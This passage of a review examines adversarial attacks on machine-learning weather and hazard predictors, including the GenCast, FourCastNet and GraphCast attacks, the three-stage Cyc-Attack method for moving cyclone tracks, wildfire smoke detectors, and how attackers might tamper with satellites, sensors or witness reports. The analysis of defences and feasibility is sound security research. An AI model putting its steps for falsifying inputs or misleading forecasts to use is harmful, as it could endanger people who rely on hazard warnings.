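| Rain, North America | 69.4 / 63.0 | 60.9 / 146.8 | 0.045 / 0.126 |
| Temperature, global | 3.05 / 0.63 | 21.6 / 14.5 | 0.009 / 0.021 |
| Solar radiation, global | 3.87 / 1.52 | 34.1 / 40.4 | 0.002 / 0.005 |

ALA came closer to the target forecast in all four tests, and its error on global temperature was a fifth of FABLE's. FABLE was stealthier, in that it changed the input less in every test and disturbed the forecast less in other places in three of the four. However, ALA preserved spatial patterns better on North American temperature.

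The rain attacks hardly worked. Trying random noise and keeping the best result gave an error of 69.0 at the target, slightly lower than FABLE's, and the best of the six methods reached 63.0. Rain is absent from most places on most days, so a rare downpour may be harder to create in these models than a warm spell. In GenCast, however, rain was the easiest of the three variables to push to an extreme, so the difficulty depends on the model and the task.

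Individual input values can also change far more than the average. On global temperature, FABLE's average change is 0.009 standard deviations, or about 0.2 °C, but the method lets any single value change by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C. This limit is far looser than the one on the GenCast attack.

### Restricting the attack to one variable or region

Arif and colleagues later developed WAAPO, a more restricted version of the unrestricted attack on FourCastNet described earlier. The attacker chooses which of the model's 20 variables to alter and where on the map, and the method resets any changes outside that selection to zero after each step.

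Two penalties make the result look natural. One applies to values larger than any in an ordinary five-day forecast, and the other to abrupt differences between neighbouring cells. The second penalty made the edges of the perturbation blend into the surroundings. Without it, the perturbation was a visible patch on the map.

Arif and colleagues first altered only the air temperature near the ground, worldwide. The forecast moved towards the false target much as it had in the unrestricted attack. When they altered the temperature only in a rectangle over South America, the forecast changed only there and did not resemble the target. They suspect that the model dilutes a local change by mixing in information from surrounding areas.

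They show these results in maps and do not report success rates. Their only results table compares the size of each perturbation with that of random noise (standard deviation 0.3) that FourCastNet had withstood in an earlier test. The last column below is calculated from their figures and the grid size.

| Attack | Share of input values altered | Overall size relative to the noise | Typical change to an altered value |
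|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, worldwide | 5% | 0.565 | 0.76 standard deviations |
| Temperature, South America | 0.3% | 0.105 | 0.59 standard deviations |

Arif and colleagues conclude that perturbations smaller than random noise can cause large errors, but the perturbations are smaller only in total. The noise alters all 20 variables everywhere, while the attack alters only one, typically changing each affected value by two to two and a half times as much as the noise does. Global surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 21 °C in the FABLE data, so the typical change is some 12 to 16 °C. The experiment shows that an attacker can steer FourCastNet through a single variable, though changes of this size are not subtle.

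### Moving a cyclone's track

Emergency planners need to know where a cyclone is going. A separate program, called a tracker, works this out from a weather model's forecast maps by finding the storm in each one and joining up its positions. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, used a method called Cyc-Attack to attack a tracker combined with Google's GraphCast, a weather model that gives one forecast rather than an ensemble.

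The tracker, TempestExtremes, finds points of low pressure with a warm core and links them into a track if they satisfy fixed rules, such as a minimum wind speed. Like a decision tree, it has no useful gradient, so Deng and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it, using GraphCast forecasts paired with the tracker's output, and computed gradients through the network instead.

The main difficulty was that cyclones are rare, with fewer than one grid cell in 10,000 containing a storm centre at any moment. The first substitute found 99% of these cells but also marked about 430 false ones on each map. Deng and colleagues then trained it to find a small blurred disc around each centre rather than a single cell. This reduced the false cells to about 13 per map but also lowered the share of true cells found to 81%.

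An imperfect substitute model can also end an attack too early, because the optimiser stops working on a target location if the substitute already detects a storm there by mistake. Cyc-Attack identifies such locations in advance and continues optimising there. It also concentrates its changes near the original and desired tracks, because more widely spread changes produced false storms and zigzag tracks.

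Altering GraphCast's input then takes three stages:

1. Alter the finished forecast until the substitute places the storm on the desired track.
2. Search for an input from which GraphCast produces something close to that altered forecast.
3. Refine the input by computing the gradient through GraphCast and the substitute together.

The second stage is hard because GraphCast computes all 38 steps of the forecast (nine and a half days) from only two weather grids. The table shows results for ten major cyclones, again with ALA as the comparison. A target track counts as matched if at least half of its positions are within two degrees (about 220 km) of the tracker's position for the storm at that time. A false track is one that never follows a target or soon leaves it. The input change is measured in standard deviations.

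| What the attacker alters | Method | Target tracks matched | False tracks | Average input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished forecast | Cyc-Attack | 75% | 8% | – |
| The finished forecast | ALA | 22% | 59% | – |
| GraphCast's input | Cyc-Attack | 65% | 24% | 0.05 |
| GraphCast's input | ALA | 4% | 64% | 0.43 |

The 65% figure depends on a generous definition of a match. When matches were counted cell by cell, the attack on the input reproduced only about 38% of the target positions. The percentages are also imprecise because they come from only ten storms.

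Deng and colleagues tested how far the attack could move Hurricane Zeta (2020) in the forecast. The attack counted as a success when the target track lay on average 180 or 240 km from the original. At 480 km, the new track followed the target at first and then diverged from it. At 755 km, no storm appeared near the target, but the original storm vanished from the forecast, so even this failed attempt hid the danger from people in the storm's path. The attack also succeeded when the goal was only to remove the storm, which was therefore easier than moving it a long way.

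Some of the perturbations were unrealistic. Each input value could change by up to three standard deviations. Winds and surface pressures stayed within the range Deng and colleagues found in 285 other cyclones. However, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, roughly the middle of the atmosphere by mass, was up to 430 metres above the highest value in that data. Deng and colleagues describe the excess as slight, but it is more than a quarter of the observed range. They expect a tighter limit on the changes would remove it, but do not report whether the attack would still work.

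An attacker does not need much computing power. After about six hours of training the substitute model, an attack on the input took about nine minutes per target on a single graphics processor.

### Smoke detectors and other hazards

Ide and Yang's wildfire study, from December 2024, predates these weather attacks and uses a much simpler method. They compared two image networks. YOLOv8n is a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbouring patches of an image, while RT-DETR-l is a transformer, which can relate any part of an image to any other. They trained both on 2,704 images and tested them on 1,661 surveillance-camera photographs, all containing smoke.

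The first test mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the whole image. At a noise level of 0.21, which mostly looked like a slight dimming, the convolutional network lost 51% of its average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and locates smoke, and the transformer lost 87%. The convolutional network tended to miss faint smoke, while the transformer began to mistake empty sky for smoke.

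Ide and Yang's result does not show that transformers are generally more fragile. They tested one network of each type, and the transformer was ten times as large and had little training data. They point out that in other studies, transformers trained on large image collections have withstood noise better than convolutional networks.

In the second test, they pasted a small picture of a cloud into each photograph at 625 positions in turn. Their own table shows that the cloud almost never removed a detection, which contradicts their conclusion that a cloud can easily make a detector miss smoke. The rate was about one in 100,000 for the convolutional network and zero for the transformer. But when a detector had missed the smoke in the original photograph, adding a cloud often led it to report smoke, in about half of cases for the convolutional network and about a third for the transformer.

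Even these rates are hard to interpret. Ide and Yang define them as averages over all 1,661 photographs, but the convolutional network had missed the smoke in only 165, so its average could not exceed 10%. The published figure presumably covers only those 165. It is also unclear what the detectors were detecting, because they rarely drew their box around the cloud itself. One network did so in 32 photographs and the other in 91, nearly always at a single position. Every test photograph contained smoke, so the study cannot show how often a cloud would cause a false alarm when there is no smoke.

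Since neither test used the gradient, a real attacker could probably do much more harm with a smaller alteration.

A search of research papers found no attacks on flood, earthquake or landslide predictors, though a wider search might find some. The closest match was *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), which tests how well earthquake detectors work with missing channels and noisy data, but does not test attacks. It notes that researchers have paid little attention even to these faults.

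### What the attacker must know and control

All four weather attacks require white-box access to the weather model. Only the tracker in Cyc-Attack could be treated as a black box. Deng and colleagues also tried a method that estimates gradients from repeated queries, but it put no storms on their target tracks.

Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an attacker without access to a weather model's parameters would need at least 1,000 queries, which would take about 500 days at a forecasting centre that runs its model every 12 hours. The attacker could instead train a copy on the published forecasts, but this would also take a long time because the attacker cannot choose the inputs. A perturbation computed on one public model might also work on another, as happens with image classifiers. None of these studies tested this kind of transfer, and Deng and colleagues leave it to future work on FABLE.

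The attacker in these studies can also edit the processed input directly, either the finished grid in the weather experiments or the image file in the wildfire study. A real attacker would usually have to start from the raw measurements.

The attacker would also have to alter the data repeatedly, because forecasting centres issue new forecasts every few hours from new measurements, and a single altered grid would affect only one forecast. Imgrund and colleagues think the repeated updates could help the attacker, since each weather estimate builds on the last and small changes could accumulate over several days, but they did not test this. They also note that developers are building models that take raw observations without a separate assimilation step. With such a model, an attacker could compute the gradient for each measurement.

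## When a large response to a small change is correct

The attacks on weather models count as successes because a tiny change to the input produced a very different forecast. This assumes that a good predictor's output changes little when its input changes little. That assumption often fails for weather because the atmosphere is chaotic. Two almost identical starting states can develop into different storms, and an accurate model has to reproduce that.

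Whether a model responds correctly depends on what the atmosphere would do if it really started from the altered state:

| | The atmosphere would change a lot | The atmosphere would hardly change |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast changes a lot | Correct sensitivity | Fragile model |
| The forecast hardly changes | Over-stable model | Correct stability |

An attacker can exploit a model that is correctly sensitive to small changes as well as one that is fragile. If someone falsifies satellite readings, even a perfect model would forecast the weather that would follow if those readings were true. Developers can train a fragile model to ignore the change, but training a correctly sensitive model to ignore it would worsen its forecasts of real weather, so the protection has to come from securing the measurements. An over-stable model is harder to attack through such changes but may miss a real storm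 that grows from a small disturbance.

### How small differences grow

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes the butterfly effect in three stages. Tiny differences first grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and heavy rain, where condensing water releases heat, and within 6 to 12 hours the cloud patterns no longer resemble each other. The differences then spread outwards through waves in the air. Finally, they grow into the large weather systems, and after about two weeks even the largest patterns are unpredictable.

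Errors in today's forecasts are large enough to affect the big weather systems from the start, and they double about once a day. The butterfly effect becomes the main way errors grow only when uncertainty about the starting state falls to about 10% of its current level. The perturbations in the GenCast attack were below that level, at either 0.25% or about 7% of the background error, depending on how one reads the limit on their size.

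Selz and Craig used ICON, a German physics-based model, on a very fine grid. They ran five forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of the current uncertainty. After 12 hours, the variance of the winds across the five had grown about 100,000-fold, so typical wind differences had grown about 300-fold, to nearly a third of the current uncertainty. As far as ICON represents it, the atmosphere responds strongly to changes as small as an attacker's. However, this growth happens wherever there are storm clouds, and it doesn't show that a small change could put a hurricane over a chosen city.

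### Learned models that respond too little

In their pilot study, *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2023), Selz and Craig ran the same experiment on Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei. After three days, the variance of the winds was five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON, which makes typical wind differences about 300 times too small. The two models roughly agreed when the starting differences were as large as the current uncertainty. The variance in Pangu-Weather was then about half that in ICON, and the maps of where the forecasts diverged were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.56).

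None of the six learned models in the 2026 study reproduced the butterfly effect consistently. Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora showed no rapid growth. GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and the second version of FourCastNet showed some, but it was spread across the map instead of concentrated where rain was falling. Selz and Craig attribute this growth to numerical noise, probably caused by the limited precision of graphics processors. The rapid growth disappeared when they ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors. A test with very small perturbations can therefore measure an effect of the hardware, and researchers who study tiny attacks need to check for this.

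*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensemble models, including GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Differences between forecasts grew realistically in weather patterns 4,000 km across or larger. At 400 km, three of the models already started with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble ever reached, so they showed no rapid growth. The fourth, a version of NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth of that variance and did not catch up.

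These three studies are less independent than they appear, because all start their forecasts on 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, averaged over several starting dates and also found no butterfly effect in learned models trained in the usual way. They trace this to the training data, which leave out the small, fast processes where the growth begins.

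They tested the explanation on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables was too stable, with errors growing about eight times too slowly. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

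Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. Its four separate networks move the forecast ahead by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network responded to tiny changes much more like ICON does, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Step length is not the only difference between them, because the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day and can add an error at each one. Still, both experiments suggest that learned models forecast well partly because they do not respond to small disturbances that affect the real weather.

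Selz and Craig see no sign that this harms everyday forecasts, which start with much larger errors. They say there may be an exception in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes, because small errors may then spread to large scales more quickly. Hazard warnings matter in those situations.

### Hurricane Florence with random noise

A model can also be too stable when the changes to its input are large. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence*, Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weather grid for 13 September 2018, the day before the hurricane reached North Carolina. They added the noise separately to each of 73 variables at every point, then used the second version of FourCastNet to forecast the next 84 hours, with 30 runs at each noise level.

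The predicted track stayed close to the real one with noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation. For surface temperature, 10% is about 2 °C at every point. At 20% and above, the predicted track was less accurate, though even at 50% the predicted storm moved in roughly the right direction.

Lizerbram and colleagues conclude that the model is robust. However, they did not run a physics-based model on the noisy grids, so the experiment cannot show whether this much stability is correct. It also provides little evidence about attacks, because the noise was random.

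Two of their other results suggest over-stability. The model made Florence too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero. When they replaced the whole grid with random numbers, most variables settled into smooth, plausible weather within 84 hours. The model evidently pulls unfamiliar inputs towards weather that was common in its training data. Intense hurricanes are rare in that data, so the same tendency could make the model forecast them as too weak and understate the hazard even without an attacker.

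When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a nonzero average, shifting each variable by at least 2% of its mean, the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. They suggest this happened because the shifted values no longer matched the averages the model uses to rescale its inputs. For sea-level pressure, a 2% shift is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth, which would require 2% more air. The result therefore does not show that a realistic bias, such as one from a slightly miscalibrated satellite, would have the same effect.

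### Whether the attacks exploited real sensitivity

To test whether an attack exploits a fragile model, researchers could run the original and perturbed grids through the same physics-based model. If the false storm appears there too, the attack probably uses a real sensitivity of the atmosphere. If it appears only in the learned model, that model is probably fragile. Random perturbations of the same size would show how much change to expect without an attack.

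Imgrund and colleagues ran their perturbed grids only through GenCast, and the earlier results for attacks on FourCastNet and GraphCast also come from learned models alone. Testing such attacks in a physics-based model would be feasible. In the pilot study by Selz and Craig, five three-day forecasts with a coarser version of ICON took 2,900 processor-core hours. At that rate, testing three attacks on each of 100 cities, plus one unaltered forecast per city, would take about 230,000 core hours, less than a fifth of what Selz and Craig used for a single experiment with the fine grid.

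Without this test, the evidence that GenCast is fragile is indirect. The attack moved its forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 m/s in two days. In the pilot study, ordinary three-day forecasts of the east-west wind about 9 km up had a typical error of less than 5 m/s, even though their starting conditions contained errors much larger than the attacker's perturbations.

However, the attacker's changes are aligned so that their effects add up, while ordinary errors partly cancel. If the wind over a city depends equally on 10,000 independent features of the starting state, alignment multiplies the effect by √10,000 = 100. If the attacker's perturbation is 0.25% of the ordinary error, its effect is then a quarter of the ordinary error's, or about 1 m/s, and a shift of 30 m/s would have to come from a fault in the model. If the perturbation is 7%, its effect is seven times the ordinary error's,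 or more than 30 m/s, and real sensitivity could explain the whole result. The calculation is rough and the number of features is invented, but it shows that the ambiguity in the published limit is enough to change the conclusion.

The nearest thing to the missing test is an attempt to improve forecasts. Vonich and Hakim, in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), used gradients to find small changes to the starting state that made GraphCast's forecasts more accurate. An attack uses the same procedure to make forecasts less accurate. The altered states also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts, but by less, so part of each change probably corrected a real error in the starting state, while the rest suited only GraphCast. However, both models learned from the same record of past weather, so they may share faults, and an improvement could carry over for that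 reason instead.

*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) also computes optimal changes to GraphCast's starting state over periods of up to 32 days. To make this practical, it uses a small version of the model with a one-degree grid, so its findings apply to large weather systems but not to the thunderstorms where the butterfly effect begins.

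Comparison with a physics-based model would not settle every case either. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that such models have known shortcomings, and that a learned model is not wrong simply because its output differs from theirs. Agreement among several physics-based models would be stronger evidence.

### Robustness that makes a predictor wrong

A predictor can also be too robust, because some small changes alter the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), showed that replacing most of an image's content can leave a classifier's output unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), applied this idea to robust models. They altered images by less than the models were built to withstand, but in a way that made people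 see a different class. The models kept their original answers, which were now wrong.

The conflict arises whenever two inputs lie within the budget of each other but have different correct answers. Suppose the true risks at two places are r₁ and r₂, and developers have trained the predictor so that its score differs by at most t between them. At one of the two places or the other, the score must then be wrong by at least

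(|r₁ − r₂| − t) / 2.

Two fields on a landmine map have the same terrain, distance to the road and history of fighting, but a farmer has reported a mine explosion in one of them. Suppose a region has 10,000 such fields, of which 160 are mined, the same share as in the Colombian data behind *RELand*. Suppose also that farmers report explosions in 20% of the mined fields and, by mistake, in 1% of the others. That makes 32 correct reports and about 98 mistaken ones, so a field with a report has about a 25% risk of being mined, compared with 1.3% for a field without one.

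A good predictor should therefore change its score a lot in response to one recorded fact. If developers made it robust, so that altering any single record could change the score by at most 3 percentage points, the score would be wrong by at least 10 points on one of the two fields. A team might then go to an empty field, or a mined one might stay at the bottom of the list.

Yet the same record is an obvious target for an attacker, who could hide a mined field by deleting its report. An attacker could also plant false reports until 5% of the unmined fields had one. There would then be 492 false reports and 32 correct ones, so a report would indicate a risk of only about 6%. The correct response to a report would be weaker because reports would be less reliable. A predictor that accounted for this would be right on average, but genuine reports would no longer stand out, which would also help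 the attacker.

Training cannot resolve this, because the two fields look the same to the predictor once someone has deleted the report. Someone has to check the record, for instance by calling the farmer. The predictor can then give confirmed reports their full weight and unconfirmed ones less. Developers can still make the predictor robust to changes that should not matter, such as a small error in the measured distance to a road.

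### Rainfall in the wrong place

Sometimes developers know which changes should not matter. *Learning Displacement-Robust Representations for Landslide Early Warning under Rainfall Forecast Uncertainty* (Ozeki, Rizk and Yamaguchi, 2026) studies a system that estimates the chance of a landslide in the next eight hours. The system combines observed and forecast rainfall with maps of slope, soil and vegetation. Forecasts often get the shape of a rain band right but place it a few kilometres off. The terrain stays where it is, so the error moves the rain onto the wrong slopes.

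Ozeki and colleagues reproduced this error in training. They shifted the rainfall maps while keeping the terrain fixed, and started each hour's shift from the previous hour's position, so the displacement built up as it does in a real forecast. They also added a little random noise. The network then learned similar representations for an original example, its shifted copies, and other examples with the same outcome.

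They used data from 19 areas of Japan, with 253 landslides in 2021 and 2022, training on the earlier 70% and testing on the rest. Each method had to detect 80% of the cases in which a landslide followed. The table shows the share of each method's warnings that were correct at that detection rate.

| Method | With observed rainfall | With forecast rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Ozeki and colleagues | 90% | 69% |
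| Soil-water index used in Japan | 36% | 32% |
| CTLGNet (neural network) | 42% | 25% |
| LiteTransNet (neural network) | 47% | 25% |

With forecast rainfall, detecting 80 cases would mean about 36 false alarms for the new system and 170 for the soil-water index. The new system also did better with observed rainfall, where there was no forecast displacement to correct, so here robustness did not reduce accuracy. Part of its lead over the other methods may come from its different design, but the same network did worse on both kinds of rainfall when Ozeki and colleagues trained it without the shifts and the matching of similar examples. They did not test the shifts separately from the matching, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

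The experiment is not evidence of robustness against attacks, because its shifts were random. An attacker would look for the most damaging shift, or change the amount of rain instead of its position. The shifts must also stay close to the size of real forecast errors. Moving a cloudburst from a steep valley to a plain 30 km away changes the risk, and a network trained to ignore that change would be over-stable.

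The same approach might work for some errors in landmine data. If reports often place an explosion a few hundred metres from where it happened, developers could shift the reported positions during training and keep the terrain fixed. That would help with misplaced reports but not with missing or invented ones.

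## How an attacker could tamper with the data in practice

The attacks on GenCast, FourCastNet and GraphCast changed numbers in a finished weather grid. In practice, only someone with access to the forecasting centre's own computers could do that. Anyone else has to change the reports from sensors, satellites or people that the centre's software turns into a grid. Security researchers call changing the grid directly a feature-space attack and changing the reports a problem-space attack.

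Let o be the measurements, b the short forecast used in data assimilation, and A the assimilation, so that the grid is x = A(o, b). In the experiments, the model received x + δ, where δ is a perturbation chosen directly on the grid. A real attacker can change only the few measurements within reach. If η is that change, the model receives A(o + η, b). Many of the perturbations that PGD would find do not correspond to any η the attacker could produce.

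### What data assimilation does to a false reading

Suppose the short forecast for one grid point and ten nearby thermometers all have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Data assimilation then gives all eleven values equal weight. If an attacker raises one thermometer's reading by 1 °C, the estimate rises by 1/11 °C, or about 0.09 °C.

Weather centres also screen measurements before they use them. Imgrund and colleagues describe hand-written rules that compare each reading with earlier and neighbouring ones, and with the centre's best estimate. In this example, a reading typically differs from the short forecast by √2 ≈ 1.4 °C. A rule that rejected readings more than three times that far from the forecast would still accept a false reading 4.2 °C above it. If the other thermometers agreed with the forecast, this false reading would raise the estimate by almost 0.4 °C.

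That is much larger than the changes the GenCast attack needed, which were typically 0.07 °C or less on the same scale. But the GenCast perturbation covered the whole globe, with coordinated values for every variable, while a single thermometer affects only its surroundings. An attacker would therefore find it harder to alter the data over a wide enough area than to make large enough changes. The attack on FourCastNet supports this, since it no longer reproduced its false target when the changes were confined to South America.

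Imgrund and colleagues accept that their attacker edits the grid rather than the measurements. They reply that the attacker only adds noise, within a limit they consider conservative, and that a polar-orbiting satellite passes over every grid point about twice a day. This is a good answer to doubts about the size and coverage of the changes, but it doesn't establish whether false satellite readings could produce the particular pattern the attack requires.

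### Which links are exposed

Ground stations stand outdoors in known places, so they are the easiest data source to reach, but each has little influence on a global forecast. Predictors that rely on a few sensors are more exposed. For example, a wildfire detector may use a single camera, so an attacker who controls that camera's view or its image file can change the entire input.

Tampering with a satellite could affect data over a wider area than tampering with a ground station. Imgrund and colleagues list several ways to do it: sabotage by staff, interference with transmissions, a break-in at a ground control centre, use of a flaw in the satellite's own systems, or deliberate falsification by the operator. They count 49 contributing satellites run by US agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. Their attack assumes control of only one satellite, so an operator that coordinated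 false readings across several might have more influence.

Most satellite instruments measure radiation, from which data assimilation infers temperature and humidity at many heights together. An attacker who changes one reading therefore shifts several grid values and cannot set each separately. Weather centres also estimate each instrument's steady bias and subtract it, which would remove much of a constant error that an attacker added.

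Private companies supply a growing share of the measurements. For example, NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, buys atmospheric data from commercial satellite operators. Arif and colleagues warn that attackers could go through companies with weaker security than a government agency. The company might not know that anyone had altered its data. The forecasting centre would still screen the readings and weigh them against other sources, so this route would make tampering easier but wouldn't give the attacker more influence per reading.

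Human reports matter most for landmine maps and violence forecasts. Often only one or two people witnessed an event, so there are few other accounts to offset a false one. Pressuring a witness or reporter can be as effective as a break-in. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) mentions an Israeli journalist who said that users of Polymarket, a betting site, had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. Conflict databases draw heavily on news stories, so changing a story can change the data a predictor receives.

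### Forecasts that are renewed every few hours

An attacker who tampers with weather data has to corrupt several forecasts in a row. To trigger both steps of the Red Cross plan in Madagascar, an invented storm that first appeared seven days before its predicted landfall would have to stay in the forecasts for four more days, until 72 hours before landfall. With a new forecast every 12 hours, the attacker would have to corrupt about eight more after the first.

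Each new forecast also leaves the perturbation less time to grow. The pattern in the earlier example grew 38-fold in five days but would grow only 4.3-fold in two. To have the same effect with two days left instead of five, the attacker would need a perturbation about nine times as large, when forecasters are watching the storm's position most closely. Small falsifications might also accumulate from one weather estimate to the next, which would help the attacker. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

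### Learning how the model responds

The attacker also has to know which changes would produce the desired forecast. With black-box access, they can only find out by tampering with the data, waiting for the next forecast, and trying again. At one forecast every 12 hours, the 1,000 queries in Imgrund and colleagues' estimate would take about 500 days. At one every six hours, they would take about 250.

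Besides the delay, the attacker would struggle to tell what the tampering did, because the weather is different at every query and the attacker never sees the forecast that the centre would have issued without the tampering. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that a black-box attacker would probably need a universal perturbation, one that works on many different days. The attacker must also falsify data again for every query, which gives the operators 1,000 chances to notice.

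Published weights (the model's learned parameters) remove this obstacle. According to Imgrund and colleagues, a learned model can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. An attacker with a private copy could run 1,000 queries in a week, all starting from the same weather, without tampering with a real sensor. With the weights, the attacker can also compute gradients instead of guessing, and the GenCast attack took only 50 rounds.

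An attacker with a private copy of the forecasting model would still lack some necessary information. The researchers computed each perturbation from a finished grid, but a real attacker must falsify the measurements before the centre has assembled that grid. The attacker would have to estimate the grid from an earlier forecast and find a perturbation that still worked if the estimate was somewhat wrong. The attacker would also need to know how much weight the centre's assimilation system gives each reading, which isn't part of the forecasting model.

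### The temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

The clearest recent case of suspected tampering with weather data involves a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris. Polymarket used the sensor's readings to settle bets on the city's daily high temperature. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the reading jumped to 22 °C at about 7 pm on 6 April 2026, after an afternoon that averaged 18 °C. Insurance Journal reports that on 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8 °C and begun to fall when the reading went from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes.

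One user won $14,000 on the first day. On the second, another staked $119 and profited by $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those odds imply about a 0.6% chance of such a temperature. The stake was 20 times the user's typical bet, and the user later deleted the account. Bets on the contracts for the two days came to about $1.4 million, with each day's total more than twice the usual amount.

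Amateur meteorologists, other traders and Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather intelligence company, noticed the spikes. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the jump. Hallali pointed out that humidity had plunged at about the same time. Warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter, so the readings are consistent with a heat source beside the sensor. People on online forums speculated that it was a hairdryer or a lighter.

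Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police. On 4 May, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation and gave it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by ANJ, the French gambling regulator. As late as July, ANJ wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". It added that Polymarket had no system for verifying the identity of its users in France. On 16 July, ANJ's president ordered internet providers to block the site. The regulator's reasons were the risk of heavy gambling losses and the possibility of manipulated bets, according to Kar-Gupta's *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (2026).

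If someone did tamper with the sensor, the case shows that a small financial motive and simple means can be enough to falsify an official measurement. It does not show an attack on a predictor, because the bets depended on the measured temperature rather than a model's output. The change was also crude. Weather centres check for readings like a jump of 5 °C in 12 minutes, and amateurs spotted this one the same evening.

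The apparent fraud worked because a single reading decided who was paid. Parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement meets a set condition, can have the same weakness. Hallali was watching the station because his company certifies such policies there. An aid programme would also be vulnerable if its trigger depended on one station. Falsifying the readings can also cause unintended harm, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the airport's weather data for take-offs and landings.

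Polymarket responded by settling its Paris bets with readings from another airport, Le Bourget, from 19 April. That replaced one single sensor with another.

### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA

Arif and colleagues recount that in September 2014 intruders compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted feeds of satellite images. *Chinese hack U.S. weather systems, satellite network* (Flaherty, Samenow and Rein, Washington Post, 2014) reports that Congressman Frank Wolf said NOAA had told him China was responsible.

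The case shows that outsiders can get into a weather agency's systems and interrupt its data, but neither account describes intruders altering a measurement. Forecasters notice when a feed stops and can rely on other sources until it returns. Slightly wrong values are harder to notice because the feed continues. Intruders who can interrupt a feed may not be able to alter it, because the website that distributes images can be separate from the system that sends measurements to forecasting models.

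### Jamming and decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in the Ukraine war interfere with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the signal with radio noise, so a receiver cannot calculate its position. Spoofing sends a false signal, so the receiver calculates the wrong position. *Russian jamming leaves some high-tech U.S. weapons ineffective in Ukraine* (Khurshudyan and Horton, Washington Post, 2024) cites confidential Ukrainian assessments of the Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell. The shell's hit rate fell below 10%, and Ukraine stopped using it.

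This is strong evidence that armies corrupt the inputs of automated systems on a large scale. However, a GPS receiver calculates its position from signal timing and contains no learned model, so the interference is not an adversarial example. The interference could still affect weather forecasts, because modern weather balloons use satellite navigation to measure wind. This side effect would more probably remove readings than shape them into a chosen pattern.

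Russia's use of car tyres on parked bombers comes closer to an attack on a learned model. When the tyres appeared in 2023, a NATO official told CNN that they seemed to be meant to protect against drones and that their effect was unknown. Some weapons compare camera images with stored images of the target. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft, according to the defence news site The War Zone.

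If Moore is right, soldiers are altering physical objects to make a model fail, which is a problem-space attack. But the tyres are in plain view, so they exceed any small perturbation budget, and there is no public evidence that anyone computed where to put them. There are also no published figures on how many weapons they have diverted. The target is a recognition system rather than a hazard-risk predictor. The tyres show that an army will try to fool machine vision when the materials are cheap, but not whether it would attempt a computed attack on a forecast.

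### Whether real attackers compute perturbations

Researchers have argued for years about whether adversarial examples are a practical threat. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), object that most papers on defences study an abstract game with no clear link to a security problem. A common example is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. They found no convincing case in which an attacker had to keep the change too small for people to notice.

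Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from industrial experience in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022). They examined phishing websites that had evaded a commercial image-based detector and found that the criminals had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping company logos. They argue that researchers should consider how much money and effort an attack takes, because an attacker will normally choose the cheapest and easiest method that works.

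Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). They found that all six attack types they considered could apply to systems in use, but that research papers often assumed the attacker had more information than an outsider would have. That assumption is more realistic for weather models with published weights.

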